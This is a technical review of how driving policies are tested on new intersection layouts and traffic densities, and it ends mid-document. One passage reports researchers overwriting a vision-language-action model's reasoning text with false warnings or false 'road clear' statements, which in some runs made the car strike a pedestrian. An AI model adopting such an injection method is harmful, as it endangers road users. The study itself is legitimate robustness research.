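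### How errors build up

Suppose the ego vehicle makes ten decisions per second, or 40 during its four-second left turn. Let e be its distance from the path it should follow, b the error that each decision adds, and a the fraction of the existing error that remains after each decision. Then

e after a decision = a · (e before it) + b

Even if b is only 2 centimetres, the outcome depends heavily on a:

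| Response to being off the path | a | e after 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Steers back | 0.9 | 0.2 m |
| Ignores the offset | 1 | 0.8 m |
| Steers further away | 1.05 | 2.4 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The same error per decision can therefore leave the car safely in its lane, at the edge of it or mostly in the next lane.

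In an open-loop test, e is zero at the start of every plan, so the test measures b and gives little information about a. An unfamiliar layout can raise both. A policy that turns with the radius suited to a right angle adds a larger error with every decision when the exit is at 75°. If it has learned to recover by lining up with the kerb of a right-angled corner, it may also correct in the wrong direction. A tester can examine recovery separately by starting the ego vehicle half a metre off its path and checking whether it returns. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test with a 4° rotation at the entry to the intersection.

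Policies trained to imitate recordings of human drivers have few examples of how to correct mistakes, because the drivers rarely stray from their lane halfway through a turn. Reinforcement learning lets a policy make mistakes and learn to correct them, but only at the intersections in its training set.

Errors in speed build up as well. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and write a short text about the situation before they output a path. On an empty road in CARLA, they replaced the text of one such model, Alpamayo v1.5, with a false warning at every step. They measured how much the warning shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds, and then how far the car fell behind when it followed these plans.

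| False warning | Planned loss over 2 s (open loop) | Actual loss after 2 s | after 4 s | after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 0.35 m | 1.6 m | 7.7 m | 14.9 m |
| Stationary car in the lane | 0.39 m | 2.1 m | 10.2 m | 20.1 m |

The distance lost grows roughly with the square of time, as it would under steady braking. With d = ½at², the figures for the stationary car correspond to extra braking of 1.0 to 1.3 metres per second squared throughout. Braking by the same amount for longer is enough to explain the growing loss, even if the model doesn't get worse as it falls behind.

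After two seconds, however, the actual loss is about five times the planned loss. This may be partly because the open-loop figure averages over the whole route, while the closed-loop figure covers only the start. The model may also respond more strongly to the warning once the car is moving slowly.

At the left turn, a delay changes which gap in oncoming traffic the ego vehicle gets. If the vehicle is 10 metres behind and travelling at 5 metres per second, it reaches the crossing point two seconds late. With one oncoming car every four seconds, the gap it judged safe may be closing by then.

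An effect can change direction between the two kinds of test. When Nguyen and colleagues gave another model, ORION, a text instruction to accelerate, its planned paths became 0.17 metres longer on average. But in closed loop, the car's mean speed fell from 6.45 to 6.35 metres per second. This drop is small and comes from three runs, so it could be chance.

### From T-junctions to four-way intersections

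*ULTRA* (2020), an early benchmark for new layouts, used unprotected left turns. Elsayed, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning policies at T-junctions without traffic lights and tested them at four-way intersections. These two shapes, combined with main roads of two to six lanes and speed limits of 50, 70 or 100 km/h, give 30 types of intersection.

If the ego vehicle starts from the stem of the T, as the benchmark's south-to-west route suggests, this turn crosses two paths, those of traffic coming from the left and cars turning left into the stem. At a four-way intersection, the turn crosses four paths, including that of oncoming cars going straight. A policy trained at T-junctions has therefore never had to give way to an oncoming car.

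The policy also gets no direct information about the new leg. Its inputs are the car's own speed and steering angle, the speed limit, a few points along the car's route, and the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles. They don't include a lane count or road map, so the fourth leg affects them only when another car arrives from it.

Elsayed and colleagues used the same traffic mix in training and testing for this task, with light traffic in 61% of scenarios, medium in 33%, heavy in 3% and none in 3%. This is better than letting the traffic change along with the layout, but the same label may describe different amounts of traffic at the two intersection shapes. The simulator adds vehicles to each route with a set probability, so a fourth leg with its own routes can add vehicles even if every probability stays the same.

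The benchmark also includes a useful check that the turns are possible. A simple hand-written driver had to complete the left turn within 1,200 time steps in more than 90% of cases, and it did so at all three traffic levels. Without this check, a tester can't tell a bad policy from an intersection where traffic never leaves a usable gap. But the main analysis covers T-junctions, and the four-way intersections used for testing need the check just as much.

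The benchmark measures generalization as the drop in performance from training intersections to test intersections, so a policy scores well if it performs equally badly at both.

Thirty types may also be too few for training. Elsayed and colleagues cite a result from ProcGen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels, where policies had to train on 10,000 different levels before they could handle new ones. Driving policies might need fewer layouts because traffic rules and lane markings make intersections resemble one another, but they might also need more because other drivers add variety that these games lack.

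### Hundreds of intersections in one city

Later benchmarks greatly increased the number of layouts. MetaDrive, a simulator from 2022, composes varied driving scenarios to test whether policies generalize. Jayawardana and colleagues consider it the closest benchmark to IntersectionZoo, but note that its mix of scenarios doesn't come from real-world data.

IntersectionZoo reconstructs 16,334 intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. Jayawardana and colleagues built each scenario in several steps:

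- They took lane counts, lane lengths, turning lanes and speed limits from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and road gradients from the US Geological Survey.
- They converted published figures for average daily traffic into flows for peak and off-peak hours, and added the neighbouring intersections so that cars arrive in realistic groups.
- They searched for the best fixed signal timing for each intersection.
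- They modelled human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car in front. They fitted it to drone recordings of real traffic.
- They added the age, type and fuel of the vehicles, along with temperature and humidity, because all of these affect emissions.

Combining the intersections with seasons, hours, engine types and different shares of controlled vehicles gives over a million scenarios, so each intersection appears in dozens of versions with the same geometry. A test on new layouts can therefore draw on at most 16,334 distinct ones, and many of those are probably very similar.

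The task is to reduce the emissions of all the traffic at an intersection. The policy controls the acceleration of some vehicles, a third of them in the main experiments, and aims to minimize

J = sum over all vehicles of (CO₂ emitted + λ · travel time)

where λ sets how much a second of delay counts. A good policy might let a car roll slowly towards a red light so that it arrives when the light turns green, without having to stop. The human-driven cars behind it then slow down too.

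The scores do not measure safety, because fixed rules keep the vehicles from colliding whatever the policy does, and a separate rule-based controller handles lane changes. A policy could do very well at this task without learning to judge a gap in oncoming traffic.

Jayawardana and colleagues measure success by the "effective emission benefit", the percentage reduction in emissions compared with human driving. They calculate it separately for each approach, or road leading into an intersection. If emissions rise or fewer vehicles get through on an approach, they use the human-driving result instead, so the benefit there counts as zero.

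Counting increases in emissions as zero can hide a lot of harm. Suppose traffic on three approaches emits 100 units each under human driving, and a policy changes this to 90, 94 and 130. Total emissions rise by 4.7%, from 300 to 314. But because the third approach counts as zero, the score is a reduction of 5.3% (16/300). The score makes sense for an operator who can switch the policy off wherever it does badly, but that requires knowing how the policy performs on every approach, which the operator doesn't know at a new intersection.

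The table shows the scores for GLOSA, a rule-based controller that lets cars coast towards red lights, and for five learning methods. PPO and DDPG are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. MAPPO and MADDPG are versions of these in which one network evaluates the joint situation of several vehicles during training. GCRL uses a graph network to model cooperation between vehicles.

| Method | Atlanta (621 intersections) | Salt Lake City (282 intersections) |
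|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 4.47% | 0.0% |
| DDPG | 2.84% | 2.95% |
| GLOSA | 2.30% | 0.95% |
| MAPPO | 1.11% | 0.61% |
| PPO | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| GCRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MADDPG was the best method in Atlanta but tied for worst in Salt Lake City, where it achieved nothing even with a new policy trained there. A developer who had tested only in Atlanta would have chosen it. The other five methods rank in the same order in both cities.

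These are in-distribution results, because each policy was trained and evaluated in the same city. The benchmark lets testers withhold some of a city's intersections from training, but Jayawardana and colleagues give no size for such a split in this experiment, so the scores may include intersections the policies had already seen. They also trained every method four times and reported the best policy, so the scores are higher than a typical training run would give.

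Jayawardana and colleagues tested transfer between cities by running PPO and DDPG policies from Salt Lake City in Atlanta without further training. Both did poorly, including DDPG, which had scored nearly 3% in Salt Lake City. They present this mainly as a demonstration of what the benchmark can do, and show the spread of results across approaches instead of a single score. Traffic flows, gradients, speed limits and signal timings also differ between the cities, so the test can't show how much of the poor performance was due to layout.

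The poor transfer might also be due to short training. Each policy trained for 5,000 episodes, which is about 18 per intersection in Salt Lake City and 8 in Atlanta if spread evenly. Jayawardana and colleagues write that they chose a length beyond which further training wouldn't help. That may be true of their algorithms and settings, but a much larger experiment suggests the amount of training can matter a lot.

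### One policy from eight maps

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy in Gigaflow, a fast simulator they built for this purpose. In self-play, the same policy controls all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learns from the experience of nearly all of them. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and about a trillion individual steps. IntersectionZoo's 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would total half a billion vehicle steps even with 100 controlled vehicles per step, about 2,000 times fewer.

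The road network was small by comparison, with eight CARLA maps and 136 kilometres of lanes in total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made 128 variants by stretching, shearing and mirroring the maps. Shearing is especially relevant to layout because moving every point 0.27 metres east for each metre it lies north turns a right-angled crossing into one at 75°. Mirroring turns driving on the right into driving on the left, but neither operation can add a leg or a lane.

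Most of the variety came from randomizing each episode. The simulator picked new starting positions, destinations, vehicle sizes and signal timings every time. It also removed some traffic lights, and in a fifth of episodes it switched all of them off, so the policy had to cross familiar intersections without signals. Each road user got its own reward weights, which made some drivers cautious and others willing to run red lights. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The policy couldn't observe which drivers had which traits, so it had to allow for all of them.

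Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training, and report that it beat the best earlier specialist on each. The CARLA benchmark is a weak test of new layouts because the policy had trained on variants of CARLA maps. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax (which runs scenarios from the Waymo dataset), are better tests because they use real road maps and starting positions, and the policy had trained on neither benchmark. Both include unprotected turns.

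| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 (1.3%) | 187 (0.4%) |
| Collisions classed as avoidable and the policy's fault | 0 | 5 |

Most of the Waymax collisions involved other cars swerving into the ego vehicle or scenarios that began with two road users overlapping. In nuPlan, nine of the 15 collisions were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made these judgements about their own policy, but they released videos of all the collisions, so others can check the judgements.

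The results are strong evidence that a policy can drive on road maps it has never seen, but weaker evidence about whole journeys through unfamiliar intersections. Scenarios in both benchmarks start from a position that a human driver reached, last only 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres, so errors have little time to build up. In Waymax, the policy also received the end of the human driver's path as a goal, which specified the exit to take.

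Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but this figure comes from a different test, in which they used their own simulator, reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to put safety first. The result shows that copies of the policy can drive safely among themselves on the road network used in training, but it isn't comparable with human crash rates.

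The experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle real maps without training on thousands of surveyed intersections. Eight maps were enough when combined with altered geometry, varied traffic and an enormous amount of practice. The experiment doesn't show which of these was essential, because the main comparison varies the length of training and keeps the maps the same. In a test where road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, the policy at first managed only the right turn. It learned the unprotected left turn and the U-turn later, and completed them reliably only after a trillion steps. Training a policy for equally long on the eight original maps, without stretching, shearing or mirroring them, would show how much the extra layouts contributed.

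The form of the policy's road data may matter as much as the variety. The policy receives the positions of nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the remaining distance to its goal along each lane, so a new intersection is a new arrangement of familiar parts. A policy that drives from camera images also has to recognise those parts on streets that look different, a problem that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge leaving out.

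A driving policy can fail when its surroundings look different from those in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues ran Alpamayo v1.5, which was trained on recordings of real driving, in the CARLA simulator. On an empty suburban road leading to a T-junction, it got stuck in all four trials and generated texts about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced these texts with a statement that the road was clear, the car completed the route every time. But when there was a pedestrian near the kerb, the same replacement made the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. Without the replacement, it had always stopped.

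### What three test intersections can establish

Studies of policies that drive from sensor data often use only a few test intersections. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained policies in CARLA at several T-junctions and four-way intersections without traffic lights, then tested them at one T-junction and two four-way intersections outside the training set.

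In the study, a policy can hand control to CARLA's built-in autopilot during training. The autopilot takes over for a few steps when the policy's estimate of an action's outcome is uncertain, or when the policy has little experience of the situation. The policy then has to drive by itself for a while before it can hand over control again. In the best version, both periods lasted five steps and the autopilot was available for half of the training. The autopilot is not used in the test.

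In fairly dense traffic, the best policy trained with advice completed 74% of test runs, compared with 67% for a policy trained without it. In the densest traffic, the figures were 61% and 55%. When advice was available for three quarters of the training, the success rate fell below that of the policy trained without any. Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that too much advice harms generalization. But they report success only at the unseen intersections, so the heavily advised policy may have learned to drive worse everywhere. Results from the training intersections would show whether it did.

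The policies set only the vehicle's speed, while a separate controller steers it along a given route. If an exit is at 60° instead of 90°, the controller handles the sharper curve. So the test mainly measures whether the policy can time its crossing at a new intersection. A policy that also steered might do worse.

A success rate pooled over three intersections can be the same for policies that perform very differently. A policy that completes two thirds of its runs at each intersection scores 67%, and so does one that always succeeds at two and always fails at the third. The first policy needs to make better decisions in general, while the second has a problem with one layout. Reporting the three rates separately would show the difference without requiring any more runs.

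Repeating runs at the same intersections is no substitute for testing at more intersections. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each version three times and evaluated every trained policy three times. The spread they report (about 5 percentage points for the two policies in fairly dense traffic) reflects random variation in training and between individual runs. It indicates how much the result might change if someone repeated the experiment at the same three intersections. The result could change much more at three different ones, as IPPO's did in the study of traffic-light control.

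Three intersections are more useful for comparing two training methods than for estimating a success rate. Both methods are tested at the same sites, so an unusually hard site lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. The gain of 5 to 7 points from advice is therefore more trustworthy than the success rate of 74%, although the gain could still be smaller or absent at other intersections. A few sites can also disprove a general claim. For example, if a policy repeatedly fails at one ordinary T-junction, it is false that the policy handles T-junctions in general.

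Success at a few intersections is weak evidence that a policy will work throughout its operational design domain. If the policy fails completely at one in ten of the intersections in that domain, a test at three randomly chosen intersections will miss all of the bad ones 73% of the time (0.9³).

So few sites also cannot show that one type of layout is harder than another. With one T-junction and two four-way intersections, any difference between the types could come from a bend, a wider lane or a building that blocks the view at a single site. *VLADriveBench* cannot show this either. Nguyen and colleagues included three intersection tasks, each with a traffic light and with a stop sign: driving straight through a T-junction, turning at the end of its stem, and crossing a four-way intersection. They ran each scenario three times per model but pooled the three tasks in their results. They included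 no other traffic, so there were no other cars at the four-way intersection's additional conflict points. The scores measure how well a model's text matches the scene and its driving, not whether it crosses safely.

In a simulator, a tester can avoid much of this confounding by building the test sites instead of choosing them from an existing town. Shearing one four-way intersection to exit angles of 90°, 75° and 60° gives three sites with the same lanes and nearly the same surroundings. If the traffic stays the same and the success rate for the left turn falls steadily from 90° to 60°, the angle is the likely cause. All three sites are still versions of one intersection, so the tester would have to repeat the comparison at other intersections to learn whether the effect is general.

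## Layout and density varied together

The effect of a skewed exit or an extra leg may depend on traffic density. This dependence is called an interaction effect, the part of a result that the separate effects of layout and density don't explain. The table gives hypothetical collision rates for one policy.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 1% | 2% |
| Four-way intersection | 2% | 9% |

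Starting from a T-junction in light traffic, heavier traffic adds 1 percentage point and the four-way layout adds 1 point. Adding both effects predicts a rate of 3% at a busy four-way intersection. The actual rate is 9%, so the interaction effect is 6 points:

interaction = 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6

A tester who varies one factor at a time runs only the first three cells, so the results would be the same whether the rate in the fourth was 3% or 30%.

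Running all four cells but reporting only averages also hides the interaction. Here the averages are 1.5% for both T-junctions and light traffic, and 5.5% for both four-way intersections and heavy traffic. Rates of 0.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 8.5% would give the same averages but an interaction of 4 points.

### Adding or multiplying

The size of an interaction depends on whether the tester adds or multiplies the separate effects. In the table, each change alone doubles the collision rate, so the predicted rate for the last cell is 3% if the effects are added and 4% if they are multiplied. If the actual rate were 4%, the interaction would be 1 percentage point on the additive scale and zero on the multiplicative scale.

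An operator deciding whether to send vehicles through busy four-way intersections needs the additive scale, because it measures the number of extra collisions. A collision rate of 9% means 60 more collisions per 1,000 turns than expected from the separate tests.

Neither scale works well when collisions are common. If the first three rates were 40%, 70% and 70%, adding would predict 100% and multiplying 122%. Multiplying the chances of *avoiding* a collision gives 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.15, or a collision rate of 85%. This method follows the same idea as the earlier calculation of collisions expected from exposure alone, and at low rates it gives nearly the same answer as adding. Readers can use whichever scale they need if a study publishes all the cells.

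### Why an interaction is likely

One reason is that the ego vehicle has to find a gap in every conflicting stream at once. Suppose it needs a 6-second gap to turn left, and cars arrive at random in each oncoming lane. Two lanes then act like one lane with twice the flow, and the earlier formula for the mean wait gives these values:

| | 480 cars per hour in each lane | 960 cars per hour in each lane |
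|---|---|---|
| One oncoming lane | 3.2 s | 8.8 s |
| Two oncoming lanes | 8.8 s | 38 s |

Adding the separate effects gives a predicted wait of 14 seconds in the last cell, and multiplying them gives 24. The real wait is longer because it grows exponentially with total flow, the number of lanes times the flow in each. The calculation even leaves out the extra time to cross the second lane.

Blocked sight is also mainly a problem when there is more than one oncoming lane and enough traffic. With a single oncoming lane, a car mostly hides the cars behind it, which will reach the crossing point later anyway. With two lanes and light traffic, the nearer lane seldom has a car in it to hide one in the farther lane. In heavier traffic, a slow queue in the nearer lane can hide a fast car in the farther one much of the time.

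Spillback occurs when a queue on an exit road grows back into the intersection. If each stopped car takes up 7.5 metres, a 60-metre exit road holds 8 cars and a 300-metre one holds 40. A queue of 4 cars fits on either road, but a queue of 12 fits only on the longer one. Of the four combinations, only the short road with the 12-car queue leaves the ego vehicle stuck halfway through its turn. IntersectionZoo can't test this, because Jayawardana and colleagues treat each intersection separately and assume that traffic stays below saturation.

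An interaction can also make a combination safer than expected. If a full queue of oncoming cars already leaves no usable gaps during the green phase, adding a second full lane gives the ego vehicle no more gaps to misjudge.

### A study that crosses lanes with demand

A factorial design tests every layout at every traffic density, so it can measure the effect of each factor and their interaction. Very few studies report results this way. Abouelazm and colleagues tested policies at three densities and three intersections, but reported only one collision rate per density, combined across all intersections. If they ran every density at every intersection, they could publish all nine rates without any new runs.

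Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DSIP*, crossed layout with traffic density, but their system controls all the traffic at an intersection without signals. Their planner proposes a path for every vehicle using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path in small steps. A search procedure then adds constraints wherever two paths conflict.

The simulations covered four-leg intersections of roads with four, six and eight lanes, counting both directions, at five levels of demand. The baselines were fixed-time signals and three signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each method had 30 runs of 1,000 seconds for each of the 15 combinations of lane count and demand.

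The five levels that Hu and colleagues call densities are traffic flows, ranging from 480 to 1,200 vehicles per hour per lane for traffic going straight, and half that for each turning direction. At the same level, an eight-lane road therefore gets twice as much traffic as a four-lane one. This keeps saturation, the ratio of demand to capacity, roughly constant across the three layouts. Comparing layouts at the same level would then show whether a larger intersection handles proportionally more traffic equally well.

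When the flow per lane is fixed, adding lanes increases the total flow and makes an ordinary left turn harder. If each oncoming lane carries the medium straight-ahead flow of 768 cars per hour and cars arrive at random, the chance that a gap across all the oncoming lanes lasts at least 6 seconds is 8% with two lanes and 0.6% with four. To keep the total flow constant instead, a tester would halve the flow in each lane when doubling the number of lanes. Both designs are reasonable, but a policy could do well in one and badly in the other.

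Hu and colleagues chart average speeds for all 15 cells. At the highest demand, the planner kept traffic moving at about 9 to 10 metres per second in all three layouts, while every signal-based method fell below 3. They plot delays only for medium demand, where the planner's average delay stayed below 15 seconds in every layout. In the planner's 450 runs, no two vehicles came within 1.5 metres of each other, the threshold for a collision warning, and there were three cases of emergency braking.

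The low speeds under traffic signals result largely from the demand levels. Traffic going straight gets 40 seconds of green in a cycle of about 120 seconds. If one queued car leaves every 2 seconds, each lane can serve 600 cars per hour. The two lowest demand levels, 480 and 600, are within this capacity, but the other three exceed it, and the highest is double. At those three levels, queues must keep growing, so the average speed depends on how long the simulation runs. Because Hu and colleagues scale demand with the number of lanes, demand exceeds capacity at the same levels in all three layouts.

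The regularity of the traffic also changes from cell to cell. Hu and colleagues draw the time between departures from a normal distribution with a mean of 3600/(nd) seconds, where n is the number of lanes and d the hourly flow per lane, and a fixed standard deviation of 1 second. With two lanes and a flow of 240, the mean is 7.5 seconds and cars are almost evenly spaced. With four lanes and a flow of 1,200, the mean is 0.75 seconds, and more than a fifth of the draws would be negative. Differences between cells may therefore reflect the cars' spacing as well as their number.

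The study is a good model for test design but provides little evidence about driving policies. Its planner controls every vehicle and has perfect communication, so it never has to predict what an oncoming driver will do. The study also recorded no collision warnings at any combination of layout and density, so its safety results can't show an interaction between the two.

### Changing density and manoeuvre at once

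In a confounded design, two things change together, so the tester can't separate their effects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, at a single simulated intersection without traffic lights. In the first test, the ego vehicle had a random destination and the traffic density was about 20 vehicles per kilometre. In the second, it always turned left across traffic and the density was about 30.

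The method, RUDC, trains a policy to do well in the worst quarter of possible outcomes. A safety filter then corrects the policy's actions, more strictly when the policy is uncertain. The table compares one version, RUDC-T, with three other reinforcement-learning methods. A violation is a run that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. The last two columns are calculations explained below.

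| Method | Violations, random destination, 20 per km | Violations, left turn, 30 per km | Expected from density alone | Rate for other manoeuvres if only the manoeuvre matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 35.3% | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| DSAC | 14.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| USL | 11.5% | 16.5% | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| RUDC-T | 4.5% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 2.8% |

SAC's violation rate rose by 14.2 points. This increase is the sum of the density effect, the manoeuvre effect and their interaction, so this difference alone cannot show how large each one is.

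If only density matters, and only through exposure, then by the earlier calculation, raising the density by half lowers SAC's chance of a run without a violation from 0.789 to 0.789^1.5, or 0.701, a violation rate of 29.9%. The same calculation comes within half a percentage point of the actual violation rate for DSAC and USL.

Suppose instead that density has no effect and left turns are harder. If a third of the random destinations required a left turn, SAC's average of 21.1% would consist of 35.3% for left turns and 14.0% for the other manoeuvres. Those figures are also plausible, as are the ones for the other methods, so the experiment can't show which of the two explanations is correct.

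Splitting the first test's results by manoeuvre would solve part of the problem without new runs. It would give the violation rate for left turns at 20 vehicles per kilometre, which could be compared with the rate at 30 to find the effect of density on left turns. Running the other manoeuvres at 30 would then cover every manoeuvre at both densities. Since all the runs use the same intersection, the results would show how density interacts with the manoeuvre but not with the layout.

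Li and colleagues describe RUDC as remarkably robust in the harder test, but whether that is right depends partly on whether the increase in violations is measured in percentage points or in proportion. RUDC-T's violation rate rose by 3.4 points, compared with 14.2 for SAC. In proportion, RUDC-T's rate grew no more slowly than SAC's, reaching 1.76 times its earlier level compared with 1.67 times for SAC. RUDC-T was still clearly safer in both tests. SAC's results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 15.8 points in the two tests.

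### New combinations of familiar conditions

A compositional test evaluates a policy on a combination of conditions that was left out of training, although each condition was included separately. For example, a developer could train a policy at T-junctions in light and heavy traffic and at four-way intersections in light traffic, then test it at four-way intersections in heavy traffic.

Training a second policy on all four cells would help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, as with withheld layouts. Suppose the first policy collides in 9% of turns in the withheld cell and the second in 5%, and both match the rates in the first table for the other three cells. Then 4 points of the 6-point interaction come from unfamiliarity, and the other 2 remain even after training on that cell.

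*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) applied this kind of test to trajectory prediction. It described about 500,000 recorded paths from the Waymo dataset in two ways. The "ego context" covers a road user's own movement, its lane and nearby signs or signals. The "social context" covers the number of other road users, their positions and how soon their paths would conflict. For each type of road user, it grouped the ego contexts into 11 clusters and the social contexts into another 11, which gives 121 possible combinations.

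They then measured how badly a simple filter predicted the paths in each cluster and withheld the hardest clusters. In the open-world test, they removed every path in these clusters from training, so at least one of the two contexts was new. In the closed-world test, they put half of each cluster's combinations back into the training data, so both contexts were familiar and only their combination was new.

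The table shows results for MTR and for a version with two additions. One is a network that combines small modules according to the two contexts, and the other is an output that predicts how difficult the path will be. The rises are averages over three displacement measures.

| Test | Model | minFDE, seen (m) | minFDE, unseen (m) | Rise from original MTR's seen error | Rise from model's own seen error |
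|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| New combination | Extended MTR | 4.41 | 4.84 | 2.8% | about 7% |
| New context | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| New context | Extended MTR | 4.28 | 5.01 | 11.5% | about 13% |

A new context raised MTR's error about three times as much as a new combination of familiar contexts. If the same held for layout and density, a developer with limited data would do better to include every layout and every density at least once than to collect every combination of a few layouts and densities. But the withheld paths were about 20% harder for the simple filter in both tests. Stoler and colleagues average the errors over bands of difficulty to reduce this problem, but some of the 5% may still come from harder paths.

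They report that their additions reduced the gap for new combinations from 5.0% to 2.8%, with both figures measured relative to the original model's error on familiar combinations. Relative to its own error on familiar combinations, the extended model's gap grew to about 7%, because it improved more on those combinations than on new ones. The extended model is still better, with lower average error on both, but the additions didn't make it less sensitive to new combinations.

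LongComp doesn't test layout against density directly. Map features are only part of the ego context, and density is one of many social features. The overall error on new combinations could therefore be low even if the error for crowded four-way intersections, for example, is high.

IntersectionZoo tests recombination with actual layout and flow settings. Jayawardana and colleagues call the ability to recombine systematicity, and distinguish it from productivity, the ability to go beyond the training data. Their productivity test is the transfer from Salt Lake City to Atlanta described earlier. To test systematicity, they generated artificial intersections from seven features and withheld the scenarios in which all seven fell within a chosen range.

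| Feature | Training range | Withheld range | Share of training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes and signal phases | six setups | two of the six | 33% |
| Inflow (vehicles per hour) | 100–600 | 400–500 | 20% |
| Green phase (s) | 20–32 | 26–29 | 25% |
| Red phase (s) | 20–32 | 26–29 | 25% |
| Lane length (m) | 100–775 | 325–500 | 26% |
| Speed limit (m/s) | 16–20 | 17–18 | 25% |
| Signal offset (s) | 1–3 | 2–3 | 50% |

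Simulated human driving did better than both PPO and DDPG in almost all cases in the withheld scenarios. Jayawardana and colleagues conclude that both algorithms fail to generalize systematically. They show the results as a histogram and give no overall percentage.

The test is easier than it sounds. Multiplying the shares shows that the withheld scenarios make up only about one in 7,400 possible scenarios. If training used the benchmark's usual 5,000 episodes, each with a new random scenario, it would have included fewer than one of them on average even with nothing withheld. The policies had also seen the same lane setups with the same inflows whenever another feature, such as the speed limit, was outside its withheld range.

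The two algorithms' failure probably has little to do with recombination. IntersectionZoo's *Benchmarking* page reports many failures for both even in the cities where they were trained, which suggests that they had not learned the task well. Their scores on the artificial intersections used for training would help test this explanation.

A developer could test layout and flow together by withholding the same two lane setups from training whenever the inflow is above 400 vehicles per hour, regardless of the other five features. That would remove about 13% of the training scenarios. The policy would still train on those two setups in lighter traffic and on the higher inflows at the other four setups.

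## How the simulated traffic shapes the result

When a tester adds vehicles to a simulation, either a recording or another model has to drive them. Suppose that a policy completes 92% of its left turns at 10 oncoming vehicles per kilometre and 80% at 20. The tester can blame the policy for the 12-point drop only if three premises hold:

1. The simulated drivers are as realistic in dense traffic as in light traffic.
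2. The conflict that the tester wants to study actually occurs in the runs.
3. A competent driver could have completed the turns that the policy failed.

Even if the premises hold, part of the drop in performance may only reflect the larger number of conflicts per turn. None of the premises is safe to assume, and the one with the most evidence against it is that the simulated traffic is equally realistic across the conditions being compared.

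### Three ways to move the other cars

In replayed (or "non-reactive") traffic, every car follows its recorded path, whatever the ego vehicle does. The behaviour was recorded from real drivers, but they were responding to a different car. If the ego vehicle crosses a second later than that car did, an oncoming car may already be due at the crossing point. With random arrivals, the chance that a car arrives in any given second is 13% at 500 oncoming cars per hour and 22% at 900. A real driver could avoid some of these collisions by slowing slightly. Replay therefore produces more false collisions in denser traffic, even if the policy's timing errors stay the same.

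The usual rule-based alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration at every moment:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is the speed at which that gap is closing. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate. The term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces the acceleration to zero as the car reaches its desired speed. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when the gap is shorter than the desired gap s\*, which consists of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a time headway T, and an extra distance for closing in on a slower vehicle.

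Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 45 km/h (12.5 metres per second), with v₀ = 50 km/h, a = b = 2 metres per second squared, T = 1.5 seconds and s₀ = 2 metres. While its lane is empty, it accelerates at 0.7 metres per second squared, even if the ego vehicle is already edging towards the lane. If the ego vehicle then enters the lane 40 metres ahead, s\* is 59.8 metres and the car brakes at 3.8 metres per second squared.

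At 20 metres, the formula gives a braking rate of 17 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver. Even with braking capped at 6 m/s², the car can stop in 13 metres, because IDM has no reaction time. A human driver who takes one second to react would hit the ego vehicle at about 29 km/h.

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds. Autoregressive models pick each car's next small movement from a fixed list, which makes its long-term behaviour hard to control. Diffusion models refine the paths of all the cars together, which is slow and can produce movements unlike those in the training data.

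Each kind of traffic can make the left turn look more dangerous or safer than it is:

| Traffic | False collision | False success |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | The ego vehicle waits for a later gap than the recorded driver took, and the car behind drives into it. | The ego vehicle uses a gap that exists only because the oncoming driver slowed down for the recorded driver. |
| IDM | The ego vehicle edges forward, and the oncoming car keeps its speed until the ego vehicle is in its lane. | The ego vehicle pulls out 20 metres in front of a car, which brakes instantly. |
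| Learned | A car fails to brake for the stopped ego vehicle, although a real driver would have. | An oncoming car slows for no reason and opens a gap that a real driver would have closed. |

Benchmarks that ignore crashes caused by the other vehicle remove some of the false collisions, such as rear-end crashes, but not the false successes.

### The same planners in different traffic

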